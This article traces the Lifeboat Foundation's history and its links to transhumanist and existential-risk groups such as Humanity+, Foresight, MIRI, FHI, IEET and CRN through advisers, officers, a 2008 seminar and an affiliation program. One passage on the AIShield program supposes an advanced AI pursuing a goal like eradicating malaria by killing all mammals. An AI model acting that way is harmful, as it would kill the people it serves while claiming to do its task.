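# The Lifeboat Foundation's relations with transhumanist and existential-risk organizations

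## The Lifeboat Foundation and the organizations around it

The Lifeboat Foundation is an American nonprofit that says it works to help humanity survive threats to its existence, especially those from new technology. Eric Klien, an entrepreneur with a background in stock-analysis software, online dating and web hosting, founded it in 2002 and is still its president. Lifeboat lists more than 3,000 people on its advisory boards. Many of them also founded, led or worked for organizations that study how civilization might end, or that promote transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to extend their lives and enhance their bodies and minds.

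Lifeboat takes its central term, "existential risk", from the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced it in 2002. Lifeboat's brochure quotes his definition of it as a risk that would either end Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might therefore count, even if nobody died when it took power. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being worldwide, whether or not it threatens extinction. Lifeboat warns in its *FAQ* of an engineered virus that could kill tens of millions of people. Such a plague would be a global catastrophe, but humanity would very probably survive it. Lifeboat addresses both kinds of risk and does not always distinguish between them.

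### From a floating city to a space ark

Klien's earlier interests were cryonics and libertarian politics. Cryonicists arrange to have their bodies preserved at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Lifeboat Foundation's *Eric Klien*, the founder's official biography, states that he has been a cryonicist since 1989 and once sat on the Investment Advisory Board of Alcor, a leading cryonics organization. An older version adds that he "became deeply involved in cryonicist politics" for a time.

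In February 1993 Klien began the Atlantis Project, a plan for a new libertarian country on a floating city off Panama. The project ran out of money and collapsed in April 1994. Its organizers had expected medical research to move to the city. "Finally, life extension technology can be pursued!" they wrote in The Atlantis Project's *Oceania*, a 1995 list of questions and answers. That hope was common among the Extropians, a transhumanist group of the 1990s, and at least one of Klien's collaborators took part in their mailing list. When someone there asked in 1997 what had become of the floating city, Crocker (1997) replied in *Re: Libertarianism and Extropia?* that "Eric is still around" and that an oversized architectural model had left the project in debt. Klien's biographies don't mention anyone who introduced him to transhumanists, so cryonics and the Extropians are only a plausible route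 into those circles.

The idea of leaving the planet dates from the same years. Around December 1993, a visitor to the Atlantis Project's headquarters noticed a space poster in Klien's office, and the two talked about colonies in orbit. In the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Lifeboat Conversation*, the visitor recalled that Klien later described the talk as one of Lifeboat's formative moments. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were the immediate reason for Lifeboat's founding.

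Lifeboat started out as a plan for escape. Klien described the plan in an August 2002 interview with Space N Stuff, a small website for space enthusiasts, published as *The Lifeboat Foundation* (2002). Lifeboat would build self-sustaining "Arks", each for 1,000 residents and 500 visitors, with some places going to lottery winners. It planned to educate the public by 2004 and, by 2018, to finish developing the technology and launch a company to put a first colony into orbit 248 miles up. Klien answered "It will be a close call" when asked whether the arks would come too late to save people from terrorists with advanced weapons.

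Dickey, Doehring and Globus later described a more detailed design in *Ark I*, with four wheels 150 meters in radius that turn about 2.4 times a minute to imitate Earth's gravity. The dates passed without a station, and the Lifeboat Foundation still writes on its program page that it "has begun design" on the ark.

### Mission, programs and advisory boards

Within a few years the arks had become one of several aims. The science-fiction writer Robert J. Sawyer joined Lifeboat's board in March 2006 and, in *Scientific Advisory Board* (2006), quoted the foundation's purpose as ensuring that humanity adopts genetics, nanotechnology and robotics safely "as we move towards the Singularity". The Singularity is the moment when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and the future becomes impossible to foresee. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects it around 2045. Lifeboat's present mission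 statement commits it to "encouraging scientific advancements while helping humanity survive existential risks" and the possible misuse of powerful technologies. Space colonies remain a fallback in case other defenses fail. Lifeboat also favors giving up some capabilities where feasible, and it objected when the US government published the genome of the 1918 flu virus online.

Klien has given an odd explanation for the mission statement's opening words about scientific advancement. In an August 2007 guest essay on Atlas Shrugs, political commentator Pamela Geller's blog, Klien described a "Religion of Science" that was gaining the ability to sacrifice humanity. Klien called the mission statement a "Trojan Horse meme" that wrapped Lifeboat's goals in that religion's language to gather the resources to save at least some people. One essay cannot establish what Klien believed for two decades,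 but it fits the 2002 interview, in which Klien complained of people who "worship at the altar of science". Many of the transhumanists Lifeboat recruited were enthusiastic about accelerating technology, and its founder, at least in 2007, regarded that enthusiasm as the danger.

Klien sold the web-hosting company Colossus in October 2005 and began working on Lifeboat full time. Ten months later, Lifeboat launched its first four programs, BioShield, InfoShield, NanoShield and Space Habitats, and announced eleven more. Its spokesman Philippe Van Nedervelde said in KurzweilAI's *Lifeboat Foundation announces new existential-risk programs* (2006) that governments and corporations "only think short term". According to Wikipedia's *Lifeboat Foundation* (2006), programs named "shield" are meant to avert a danger, and those named "preserver" are meant to help people survive a catastrophe.

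NanoShield, a fair example of a Lifeboat program, amounted to a written proposal and an appeal for money for theoretical research. It addresses "gray goo", a hypothetical swarm of tiny self-copying machines that eats the living world. Lifeboat proposes a network of sensors and countermeasures, none of which exists, that would work like an immune system. It concedes that the owners of such a shield could use it to oppress people, or that a software bug could turn it destructive. When Lifeboat opened a fund for the program in January 2008, Van Nedervelde ruled out paying for "orbiting laser platforms in the near future", according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008). The money was to go to a study by Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology theorist on Lifeboat's board. In *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship"*, Freitas proposed to study whether machines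 that assemble things atom by atom would make too many errors at room temperature to copy themselves in the wild. If they would, ordinary warmth would rule out the microscopic version of the disaster.

AIShield is likewise a document, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. In *Lifeboat Foundation AIShield*, Bach, Berleant and Potapov warn that such a machine might do terrible harm while pursuing a harmless-sounding goal. If told to eradicate malaria, it might eradicate all mammals. They support Friendly AI, a term the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined for an advanced AI designed to have goals that are good for people. They add their own requirement that the machines have empathy.

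LifePreserver fits the naming rule only loosely. It collects news of research on aging and gives practical advice on living long enough to benefit from future treatments. The program has much to do with transhumanism but little to do with existential risk as Bostrom defines it, because aging kills individuals without threatening the species.

The advisory boards are nominally responsible for the programs. The Lifeboat Foundation (2011) counted 38 boards, on subjects from particle physics to space settlement, and 26 programs. In the same announcement, it said that its advisers, unlike those of most organizations, provide "action as well as words", and credited them with writing reports, donating money and organizing events. People generally join by invitation. For instance, Lifeboat invited Christian Munthe, a philosophy professor, as an expert on ethics (University of Gothenburg, *Christian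 Munthe joins the scientific advisory board of The Lifeboat Foundation*). Members can write to one another through a mailing list open to every board, and some boards also have their own lists.

### Six neighboring organizations

Nick Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) as a membership organization in 1998. Its members argued for the ethical use of technology to improve human abilities, and its officers worried early on that only the rich would have access to that technology. The WTA rebranded itself as Humanity+ in 2008. It is still an active educational nonprofit, and the designer and author Natasha Vita-More is its executive director.

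The Foresight Institute is the oldest of the six. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded it in 1986, the year Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, the book that started the worry about gray goo. The institute became known for its work on nanotechnology. Today, under chief executive Allison Duettmann, it supports a wider range of research through grants, prizes and fellowships. Foresight Institute's *About* still lists Peterson among those who oversee it.

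Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and still works under that name. Its early program was based on one long paper, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which described the design features that would make an artificial mind benevolent and analyzed how its psychology would differ from a human one. The institute had ties to Foresight from the beginning. Yudkowsky, who was a Foresight Senior Associate, announced the paper's draft on Foresight's website in *"Friendly AI" now open for commentary* and hoped to discuss it at a Foresight gathering that weekend.

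Oxford University established the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 as a research center within the Faculty of Philosophy and the Oxford Martin School. Bostrom directed it from its founding until it closed on April 16, 2024. Its staff, including Anders Sandberg and Toby Ord, worked on large questions about humanity's prospects and did much to make existential risk an academic subject.

Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank close to the WTA, in 2004. Its outlook is "technoprogressive", meaning that its fellows want technology to increase freedom and well-being in democratic societies. Hughes still leads the institute.

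The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) was much smaller. Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix founded it in 2002 to study the dangers of advanced nanotechnology, in particular molecular manufacturing, or building products atom by atom. Treder was leading it in 2008.

These organizations shared people long before Lifeboat had much to offer them. Bostrom helped found two of them and directed a third. Overlap with Lifeboat's boards is by itself weak evidence of dealings between Lifeboat and these organizations, because in a circle this small the same names would appear even if there were none.

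### Four kinds of link

Lifeboat is linked to other organizations in four ways: listed advisers, shared officers, joint projects and formal affiliations. Its written support for another group's ideas, such as its support for MIRI's in AIShield, fits none of these categories because MIRI did not have to do anything to receive it.

A listed adviser is a person whose name Lifeboat publishes on one of its boards. A listing is reasonable evidence that Lifeboat sought the person out, and better evidence that the person agreed to advise if they have announced it too, as Sawyer did. It does not show that the adviser did any work, and it does not commit the adviser's employer to anything. Lifeboat's own wording can obscure these limits. Its December 2024 news said that "our" David Bray and four others would speak at NextMed Health, a medical conference, with no sign that they would speak for Lifeboat.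 Other publishers can also make a listing look more significant than it is. LittleSis, a database of connections among influential people, puts Yudkowsky's tie to Lifeboat under "Board Memberships", a heading that would suit a director with a vote on the budget. The title of adviser also means different things at different organizations. When IEET (2015) created an advisory board, it said the seventeen members would help promote its mission, and it invited inquiries from others who might like to join.

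A shared officer holds posts with real duties in two organizations, such as director, fundraiser or head of strategy. If the posts overlap in time, the officer can pass information between the organizations and perhaps give each some influence on the other. A person who left one post before taking the other links them only through experience and acquaintance. Organizations remain separate even when they share an officer. Bostrom's role at IEET did not make FHI a transhumanist body, because FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy.

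A joint project requires both organizations to contribute something an outsider can check, such as staff time, money or a venue. In January 2009 the Lifeboat Foundation (2009) announced a "triple partnership" with the website Nanotech-Now and *The American Journal of Bioethics* to produce a monthly column on the ethics of nanotechnology. Lifeboat would supply the editor and writers, Nanotech-Now would run the column on its homepage, and the journal would promote it and help produce podcasts. The cooperation was real, and the first column was already in print, but the project was narrow and relied on one person, Summer Johnson, who edited the column and was both a Lifeboat adviser and the journal's executive managing editor. The partnership is therefore little evidence of what the journal's other editors thought of NanoShield or the arks.

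A formal affiliation exists when someone with the authority to bind an organization accepts another organization as an affiliate, chapter or member. It is the best evidence of an institutional position, though only for the period it covers, and it may involve no activity for years. The word "partner" on a website does not establish an affiliation. Lifeboat has counted its supporters loosely. In Space N Stuff's *Interview with Eric Klien, Part II* (2003), Klien cited IBM, Microsoft and Sun as sources of growing strength, but the companies had offered only to match their own employees' fees and donations. If only Lifeboat has announced an affiliation, it remains Lifeboat's claim until the other organization confirms it.

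## What membership lists, job titles and program documents show

According to Wikipedia, in October 2006 Michael Anissimov was Lifeboat's fundraising director and Michael Vassar was its director of long-term strategy. Both also worked for Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, and Vassar later became its president. Most of the other overlaps are weaker, with someone listed on one of Lifeboat's boards and employed elsewhere.

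### Anissimov and Vassar

Anissimov was the Singularity Institute's advocacy director before he began fundraising for Lifeboat. He also wrote for Lifeboat's blog. A January 2007 post, which survives in Lifeboat Foundation's *Archive for the ‘nanotechnology’ category*, introduces his interview with Alan Goldstein, a Lifeboat adviser who worried about tiny machines that work on biological principles. According to his profile on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI-safety research, Anissimov was also the institute's media director and helped organize its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2009 to 2012. Neither source gives the date he left Lifeboat, so it is unclear whether he held posts at both organizations at once.

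Vassar was more involved in Lifeboat's proposals. In 2006 he and Robert Freitas wrote the proposal for NanoShield, Lifeboat's imagined immune system against hostile nanotechnology. He also belonged to a task force of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), for which he wrote *Corporate Cornucopia*. The report argued that molecular manufacturing would be the largest commercial opportunity of all time, but that companies would struggle to profit from it because it would be so sudden, so easy to copy and so important to armies. They would therefore develop it more slowly than the size of the opportunity suggests.

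In the summer of 2007 Vassar raised a $200,000 challenge grant for the Singularity Institute, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Michael Vassar*. (A donor pays a challenge grant only if others give too.) Freitas wanted a total of $30,000 for the study that Lifeboat's NanoShield Fund was set up to pay for, less than a sixth of that grant. Lifeboat's biography of Vassar mentions neither a comparable sum raised for Lifeboat nor his strategy post, which he may have given up by the time it was written. He was president of the institute until January 2012, according to Edge's *Michael Vassar*, a profile on a science and ideas website.

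Working for both organizations did not require Vassar to accept all their views. According to Lifeboat's biography, he supported the institute's Friendly AI proposal but was "concerned about the realism of this approach".

### Advisers from the neighboring organizations

Freitas had ties to almost all of these groups. He was honorary vice-chairman of the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) and curator of the Foresight Institute's gallery of nanomedicine art, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Robert A. Freitas Jr., J.D., FLF*. In 2002 he and Chris Phoenix, who co-founded CRN that year, published a paper on a machine to replace human blood. Lifeboat made Freitas a fellow and the head of its Nanomedicine Division.

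Lifeboat and Foresight both gave Freitas prizes, but for different parts of his work. Lifeboat's 2006 Guardian Award, which he shared with Sun Microsystems co-founder Bill Joy, was for his warnings. In *2006 Guardian Award Winners Develop Defenses Against Harmful Nanotechnology and Biotechnology* (2006), Lifeboat credited him with showing that a single gray-goo attack could, at worst, end all life within three hours. When Foresight gave him its communication prize in 2007, its president, Pearl Chin, praised his work on the medical benefits of molecular manufacturing. The two prizes therefore don't show that Foresight shared Lifeboat's fears.

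Lifeboat's board list includes both founders of the WTA, Nick Bostrom and David Pearce. Together, Bostrom's *CV* and Edge's *Nick Bostrom* confirm his posts at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and in the WTA. The list also includes Max More, who founded the Extropy Institute. LittleSis names him as a board member of Humanity+, the WTA's later name. Lifeboat's adviser pages include one for Natasha Vita-More, the executive director of Humanity+ (Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Natasha Vita-More*).

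The only evidence for Yudkowsky is one entry in LittleSis, a database that users edit. LittleSis also connects Anissimov, Vassar and the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt with Humanity+, but it gives no dates for these connections and misspells Vassar's first name. Such entries can help researchers find better sources, but they are weak evidence on their own.

Anders Sandberg is the clearest case of an FHI researcher who contributed work to Lifeboat. He wrote a Lifeboat special report, *Warning Signs for Tomorrow*, and Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Anders Sandberg* describes him as an FHI research associate who is "currently" working on a European project about human enhancement. University of Oxford's *Anders Sandberg* dates his work on that project to 2006 and 2007 and the start of his FHI fellowship to 2007, so Lifeboat evidently wrote the biography around then and did not update it. Foresight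 Institute's *Senior Fellow Anders Sandberg* also lists him as a senior fellow there.

Foresight has few other links to Lifeboat. Foresight Institute's *Directors and Advisors* lists Sonia Arrison, a writer on longevity and a Lifeboat adviser, as a board member. Foresight Institute's *Christine L. Peterson* lists five other organizations that Peterson, who co-founded Foresight, advises. They include MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, but not Lifeboat. The nanotechnology theorist J. Storrs Hall appears only as a subject of Lifeboat's column on Nanotech-Now, where the research engineer Tihamer Toth-Fejel discussed Hall's idea for a weather-controlling machine in September 2010. The column shows an interest in Hall's ideas but doesn't establish whether he ever advised Lifeboat.

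James Hughes was International Secretary of the WTA and executive director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) when FHI published his biography on the site for its Global Catastrophic Risks conference. Those posts link the WTA to IEET, but they are not evidence that he had a seat at Lifeboat.

Lifeboat also has links to later existential-risk research. In 2012 the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Lifeboat lists Tallinn as an adviser, and its *Baron Martin Rees* describes Rees as still serving on its Scientific Advisory Board. Lifeboat gave Rees its Guardian Award in 2004.

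| Person | Role elsewhere | Role at Lifeboat | Dates given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Anissimov | Media director, Singularity Institute | Fundraising director | Lifeboat 2006; Singularity Summit 2009–2012 | Wikipedia; Alignment Forum |
| Michael Vassar | Fundraiser, then president, Singularity Institute; CRN task force | Director of long-term strategy; adviser | Lifeboat 2006; institute fundraising 2007, president until 2012 | Wikipedia; Lifeboat Foundation; Edge |
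| Robert Freitas | Honorary vice-chairman, WTA; gallery curator, Foresight | Adviser and fellow; co-author of NanoShield | Lifeboat 2006 | Lifeboat Foundation |
| Nick Bostrom | Co-founder, WTA and IEET; director, FHI | Adviser | WTA 1998; FHI 2005–2024 | Bostrom; Edge; Lifeboat's board list |
| David Pearce | Co-founder, WTA | Adviser | WTA 1998 | Lifeboat's board list |
| Max More | Board member, Humanity+ | Adviser | None | LittleSis; Lifeboat's board list |
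| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Founder, Singularity Institute | Board listing of unclear kind | Institute 2000 | LittleSis |
| Natasha Vita-More | Executive director, Humanity+ | Adviser | None | Lifeboat Foundation |
| Martine Rothblatt | Link to Humanity+ of unclear kind | Adviser | Lifeboat 2008 | LittleSis; Lifeboat Foundation (2008) |
| Anders Sandberg | Research fellow, FHI; senior fellow, Foresight | Biography and special report | FHI from 2007 | Lifeboat Foundation; University of Oxford; Foresight Institute |
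| Sonia Arrison | Board member, Foresight | Adviser | None | Foresight Institute; Lifeboat's board list |
| Martin Rees | Co-founder, CSER | Adviser | Lifeboat award 2004; CSER 2012 | Lifeboat Foundation |
| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder, CSER | Adviser | CSER 2012 | Lifeboat Foundation; Lifeboat's board list |
| James Hughes | International Secretary, WTA; executive director, IEET | Not established | None | Global Catastrophic Risks |

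Lifeboat seems to have mostly publicized its ties to these organizations without their doing the same. Foresight's page of directors and advisers names other organizations, including the Long Now Foundation and the X Prize Foundation, but not Lifeboat or its programs. Edge credits Vassar with papers he wrote with Freitas on the dangers of molecular manufacturing, but it doesn't connect them with Lifeboat, though it links his other report to CRN. Freitas does list the Guardian Award among his honors. It is unclear whether the WTA, the Singularity Institute or FHI ever listed Lifeboat in return.

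### How people joined

Klien believes in "assembling the largest collection of the best people he can find", according to his Lifeboat Foundation biography, and he recruited them partly by email. In October 2005 he wrote to offer Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, a seat on the scientific advisory board. Aaronson declined and published his reply in *Missing the boat* (2005). He was "honored (and surprised)", but he thought the risk of gray goo was small and saw no way to tell whether a space ark would make catastrophe more or less likely. Climate change, shrinking forests and freshwater supplies, and the spread of nuclear weapons seemed more pressing to him.

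Aaronson's surprise suggests that Lifeboat invited people it had not dealt with before, and his reasons show that it did not first check whether they agreed with its priorities. If he had accepted out of politeness, his name would appear on the list much as Bostrom's does. A list of advisers also leaves out everyone who refused, so it can't show how the people Lifeboat approached generally regarded it.

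When people accepted, their employers often announced it. The University of Gothenburg's announcement about Christian Munthe named other members, including the philosophers Peter Singer and J.J.C. Smart. Elon University's *Janna Anderson named to Lifeboat Foundation advisory board* reported that Anderson, a communications professor, had a place on the futurists' board. Both announcements were staff news. The universities described Lifeboat largely in the words of its own mission statement and did not judge its work.

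Some advisers helped the Lifeboat Foundation. In 2006 the science-fiction writer David Brin rewrote the timeline on its website, and Bill Joy made suggestions about the site's graphic design. These were small contributions compared with building a defense against nanoweapons. The membership as a whole shows little sign of activity. The mailing list for all advisers shows only 40 conversations, about one for every 75 people on the boards. Individual boards have separate lists that may add to that, but so few conversations on the general list are hard to reconcile with a working think tank of 3,000 people.

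### Growth and dilution

Lifeboat had 221 advisers in October 2006 and announced Rothblatt as its 500th in January 2008. The law professor John McGinnis became number 1,500 on August 27, 2011, and the software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram became number 1,600 three months later, according to the Lifeboat Foundation (2011). Lifeboat was adding slightly more than one adviser a day. It now counts more than 3,000, and Lifeboat Foundation news items from the turn of 2025 show new members joining on consecutive days.

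Lifeboat had 24 programs in January 2008 and 26 in August 2011, a period in which it added a thousand advisers. In January 2026 its home page listed twelve under "Current Programs", and NanoShield, almost twenty years old, was at version 0.90.2.13.

Growth on this scale changes what an overlap means. Leaving aside Anissimov, who was staff, and Hughes, the table has twelve people. Suppose all twelve had been on the boards from the start, which is generous, since Rothblatt at least joined later:

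| Date | Advisers | Share made up by the same twelve |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 221 | 5.4% |
| January 2008 | 500 | 2.4% |
| November 2011 | 1,600 | 0.75% |
| Now | 3,000 | 0.4% |

To keep the 2006 share, Lifeboat would now need about 163 such people. It may have more than twelve, because nobody has compared all 3,000 names with the staff and officers of the other organizations. Counting ordinary members would raise the number further, since the WTA alone once had some 4,400. The percentages are therefore minimums, but they show that the overlap can shrink as a share of the boards without anyone resigning. A dozen prominent transhumanists and risk researchers would have been a visible part of Lifeboat in 2006, but they are little guide to the rest of a group of 3,000 that includes psychiatrists, lawyers and the political commentator Pamela Geller.

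### Borrowed ideas

Lifeboat's programs owe more to related organizations than the membership figures suggest. Lifeboat borrowed Bostrom's ethics as well as his definition of existential risk. In 2006 Wikipedia described Lifeboat as founded on the premise that nothing does more good than making human extinction less likely. It supported this premise with Bostrom's advice that utilitarians, who want to bring about as much well-being as possible, should in practice "Minimize existential risk!" Lifeboat could use this argument without any help from Bostrom or FHI.

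NanoShield began partly as a response to Foresight's co-founder Eric Drexler, who had warned of gray goo and proposed an "active shield" of defensive machines. The Lifeboat Foundation presents its design as an improvement, arguing that Drexler's shield had only specific immune responses while NanoShield would also have non-specific ones. In a living body, a specific response attacks an invader the immune system has learned to recognize, and a non-specific one acts against intruders in general. The program links Lifeboat to Foresight's ideas, to CRN through Vassar and to the WTA through Freitas. But Vassar and Freitas wrote it for Lifeboat, and there is no sign that any of those organizations adopted it.

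Of these borrowings, the one in the AIShield program has lasted longest. In January 2026 the Lifeboat Foundation still supported "initiatives like the Friendly AI proposal" by MIRI. It had updated the institute's name from the Singularity Institute in that text, but its older list of questions and answers still recommends the Singularity Institute's proposal as the best protection against robots that might become dangerous "as early as 2035".

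The program still departs from Yudkowsky's thinking. In one passage of AIShield, Bach and colleagues share his view that an artificial mind could be quite unlike a human one. They write that human drives come from evolution and are not necessary for intelligence. Elsewhere, however, AIShield advises giving advanced machines equal rights, because machines without them would be less inclined to grant rights to people. That advice assumes machines would have something close to human resentment, or at least a sense of fair exchange. AIShield also says that self-awareness might arise by accident, perhaps within the internet, and proposes questioning advanced systems regularly for signs of it.

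The Lifeboat Foundation also has its own Friendly AI project. It has invited volunteers to send in flowcharts of questions and answers for its AI, which it described as two programs, one running on its own website and one elsewhere. At the start of 2025 it was still asking visitors to "help us fund interactive Friendly AI research". The project's scripted answers have little in common with what Yudkowsky meant by "Friendly AI".

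## What joint events and formal affiliations show

In the autumn of 2008, Lifeboat co-hosted a one-day seminar in California with the think tank IEET and the nanotechnology nonprofit CRN. The event required the other organizations' consent, whereas Lifeboat could borrow ideas from Bostrom or Drexler without asking. The seminar is the best documented of Lifeboat's dealings with transhumanist and existential-risk organizations. Its formal ties to them are much weaker. Lifeboat does not appear among the known affiliates of Humanity+, and the one organization it is known to have absorbed came from the space movement.

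### The Mountain View seminar

The seminar grew out of a conference in which Lifeboat had no known part. From July 17 to 20, 2008, FHI brought researchers to Oxford to discuss dangers ranging from supernovae to nuclear terrorism, according to Oxford Martin School's *Conference*. Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković organized it around *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book of essays they had just edited. James Hughes of IEET spoke there, as did Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix of CRN. A week later, Hughes announced an IEET "follow-on event", co-sponsored with CRN, at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View on November 14 (Hughes 2008, *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford*).

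Lifeboat joined the seminar's organizers late. *GLOBAL CATASTROPHIC RISKS* (2008), posted on a women's bioethics blog on September 17, gives the seminar's full title, "Global Catastrophic Risks: Building a Resilient Civilization", and names only IEET and CRN as organizers. A newsletter that IEET sent around October 1 also named only those two. On October 6, KurzweilAI's *GLOBAL CATASTROPHIC RISKS* (2008) listed Lifeboat as a third organizer, and Lifeboat issued a press release the same day. Lifeboat therefore seems to have joined in the first days of October, or slightly earlier if the newsletter was out of date. By then the others had already chosen the theme, date, venue and six speakers.

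The press release made Lifeboat's part sound larger than that. Its headline was "First Lifeboat Foundation Conference", but the text described Lifeboat only as "supporting its first conference" and sponsoring it along with IEET and CRN. The Lifeboat Foundation (2008) asked readers for donations and reported raising $1,000 toward a goal of $2,500, the price of 25 early tickets at $100 each. It is unclear whether Lifeboat reached the goal. The release also invited potential speakers to write to a Lifeboat address, which suggests that Lifeboat could at least pass on proposals for the program.

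Lifeboat then announced that "The Lifeboat Foundation's" Jamais Cascio, James Hughes, Mike Treder and Eliezer Yudkowsky would take part. This is better evidence than a LittleSis entry that Lifeboat itself counted Hughes and Yudkowsky among its people. But Hughes ran IEET and Treder ran CRN, so Lifeboat was claiming the heads of both its co-organizers. Cascio, a futurist, was an IEET fellow, and Yudkowsky worked for the Singularity Institute. The organizers had announced all six speakers, including these four, before Lifeboat joined. A reader who didn't know this or the speakers' other affiliations could easily have concluded that Lifeboat was supplying most of them.

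The other two announced speakers were Bostrom and William Potter, who directed a center for nuclear nonproliferation studies. Neither appears in the list of talks that IEET published two days after the seminar. Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's colleague at FHI, gave the opening keynote, an overview of the risks with a warning about how people assess them. Sandberg was on the program by November 9, when Dvorsky (2008) listed the speakers, without Bostrom, in *Goin' to California for a pair of conferences*. No source explains the change. Bostrom's absence is not evidence of his opinion of Lifeboat, especially since he had agreed to speak, or had at least been announced, before Lifeboat was involved.

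IEET's *Reports from Global Catastrophic Risks conference in Mountain View CA* (2008) lists twelve talks by eleven people:

| Speaker | Affiliation IEET gave | Subject | In the September announcement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anders Sandberg | Oxford University | Overview of the risks | No |
| Jamais Cascio (two talks) | IEET; Institute for the Future | Resilience | Yes |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Singularity Institute | Cognitive biases in judging risk | Yes |
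| Martin Hellman | Stanford University | Nuclear deterrence | No |
| Bruce Damer | DigitalSpace | Asteroids and comets | No |
| Mike Treder | CRN | Nanotechnology | Yes |
| Tad Hogg | Hewlett Packard | Surveillance with tiny sensors | No |
| Alan Goldstein | Industrial Nanobiotechnology | Artificial life | No |
| J. Storrs Hall | Author | A weather-controlling machine | No |
| George Dvorsky | IEET | Political extremism | No |
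| James Hughes | IEET | Transnational governance | Yes |

IEET did not introduce anyone as representing Lifeboat, but Goldstein was a Lifeboat adviser, and his name was not among the six announced in September. Lifeboat may have brought him in, though it is just as possible that IEET or CRN knew his work on nanotechnology. Hall spoke about the same weather machine that Lifeboat's Nanotech-Now column discussed two years later, so the column may have drawn on the seminar.

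IEET wrote in its report that IEET, CRN and Lifeboat "hosted" the meeting, and on a separate page with Sandberg's keynote that the three "sponsored" it. These acknowledgments are better evidence than the press release, because Lifeboat did not write them and IEET had nothing left to promote. They show that IEET was willing to appear beside Lifeboat in public and thought its help deserved credit, but not that IEET or CRN wanted anyone to build NanoShield or a space ark. Organizers of a small seminar have good reason to credit anyone who brings money and publicity, whatever they think of that supporter's other plans.

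In his post, Dvorsky, who was an IEET director, called the seminar IEET's symposium and didn't mention Lifeboat. He also left out CRN, which had been a co-sponsor from the start, so it would be a mistake to read much into his omission of Lifeboat.

### Convergence 08 and other gatherings

A larger event, Convergence 08, took place in the same building on the two days after the seminar. It was an "unconference" on nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. Participants set much of the program themselves, but there were also scheduled debates on synthetic biology, longevity and artificial intelligence. Foresight Institute's *nano bio info cogno revolutions to be explored at convergence08 unconference* lists six supporting organizations (including Foresight, Humanity+ and the Singularity Institute), four cooperating organizations and two corporate sponsors, but not Lifeboat.

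Lifeboat was very probably not a sponsor of Convergence 08. It is missing from all the sponsor lists, including the one it reprinted on its own blog in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), and an organization so ready to advertise its connections would hardly have left itself out. Absence from a single list would be weaker evidence. The September announcement of the seminar counts IEET as a co-sponsor but Foresight's release omits it, so an organization could evidently be left off one list and still have had a part.

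It is unclear why Lifeboat was not a sponsor. Humanity+ and Foresight may have turned it down, but they may equally never have asked it, or Lifeboat may have had no money to spare. It was still looking for $1,500 for the seminar the day before. People connected with Lifeboat were welcome at Convergence 08, where The World Transformed, an internet radio show, interviewed Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Michael Anissimov, who had been Lifeboat's fundraiser two years earlier.

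The Singularity Institute's own conference that autumn is a similar case. *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)* (Klein, 2008) named fifteen partners for the October meeting in San Jose, including Foresight and the Long Now Foundation but not Lifeboat. Another partner was United Therapeutics, founded by Martine Rothblatt. KurzweilAI's *Lifeboat Foundation signs 500th member of scientific advisory board* (2008) had introduced her as a new Lifeboat adviser that January. Her firm could thus support the Singularity Institute without Lifeboat having any role. Two years later, *Singularity Summit 2010 in San Francisco to Explore Intelligence Augmentation* (McCabe, 2010) advertised the institute's next San Francisco meeting on Lifeboat's blog. An organization can give an event free publicity like this without becoming its partner.

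FHI's connection to Lifeboat is even weaker. FHI was not listed as an organizer of the Mountain View seminar, although the seminar shared the title "Global Catastrophic Risks" with the Oxford conference and the book. FHI held its own follow-up, a workshop in Oxford on July 21, with the Policy Foresight Programme. Participants discussed how governments, particularly the British government, could make society more resilient. Sandberg's keynote, at a meeting IEET had planned, is the only known contribution by FHI staff to an event that Lifeboat co-hosted.

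### The Humanity+ affiliation program

While it was still called the WTA, Humanity+ began a formal affiliation program for other organizations. The best account of the program comes from the Mormon Transhumanist Association, which combines transhumanism with Mormon belief and affiliated in 2006. From then on, every voting member of the Mormon group was also a voting member of the WTA, according to Cannon (2010) in *MTA Affiliation and Unaffiliation with Humanity+*. The Mormon group's members gave the WTA money and administrative help, and the WTA helped the group grow. Those terms can't have suited every affiliate, since some had no voting members to share, but they show that affiliation could be much more than nominal.

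Humanity+ ended the program on April 6, 2010. Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Humanity+ Affiliation Program Terminated* (2010) names seven former affiliates:

- BLTC Research
- the Immortality Institute
- IEET
- The Longevity Meme
- the Mormon Transhumanist Association
- the Singularity Institute
- Transhumanist Arts and Culture

Lifeboat is not on the list of affiliates, and the list is probably complete, because Cannon also counted six affiliates besides the Mormon one. Lifeboat was therefore almost certainly not an affiliate when the program ended. It might have belonged earlier and left, but there is no sign of that, or of a failed application. Its size would not have kept it out, since one affiliate, The Longevity Meme, was little more than a website.

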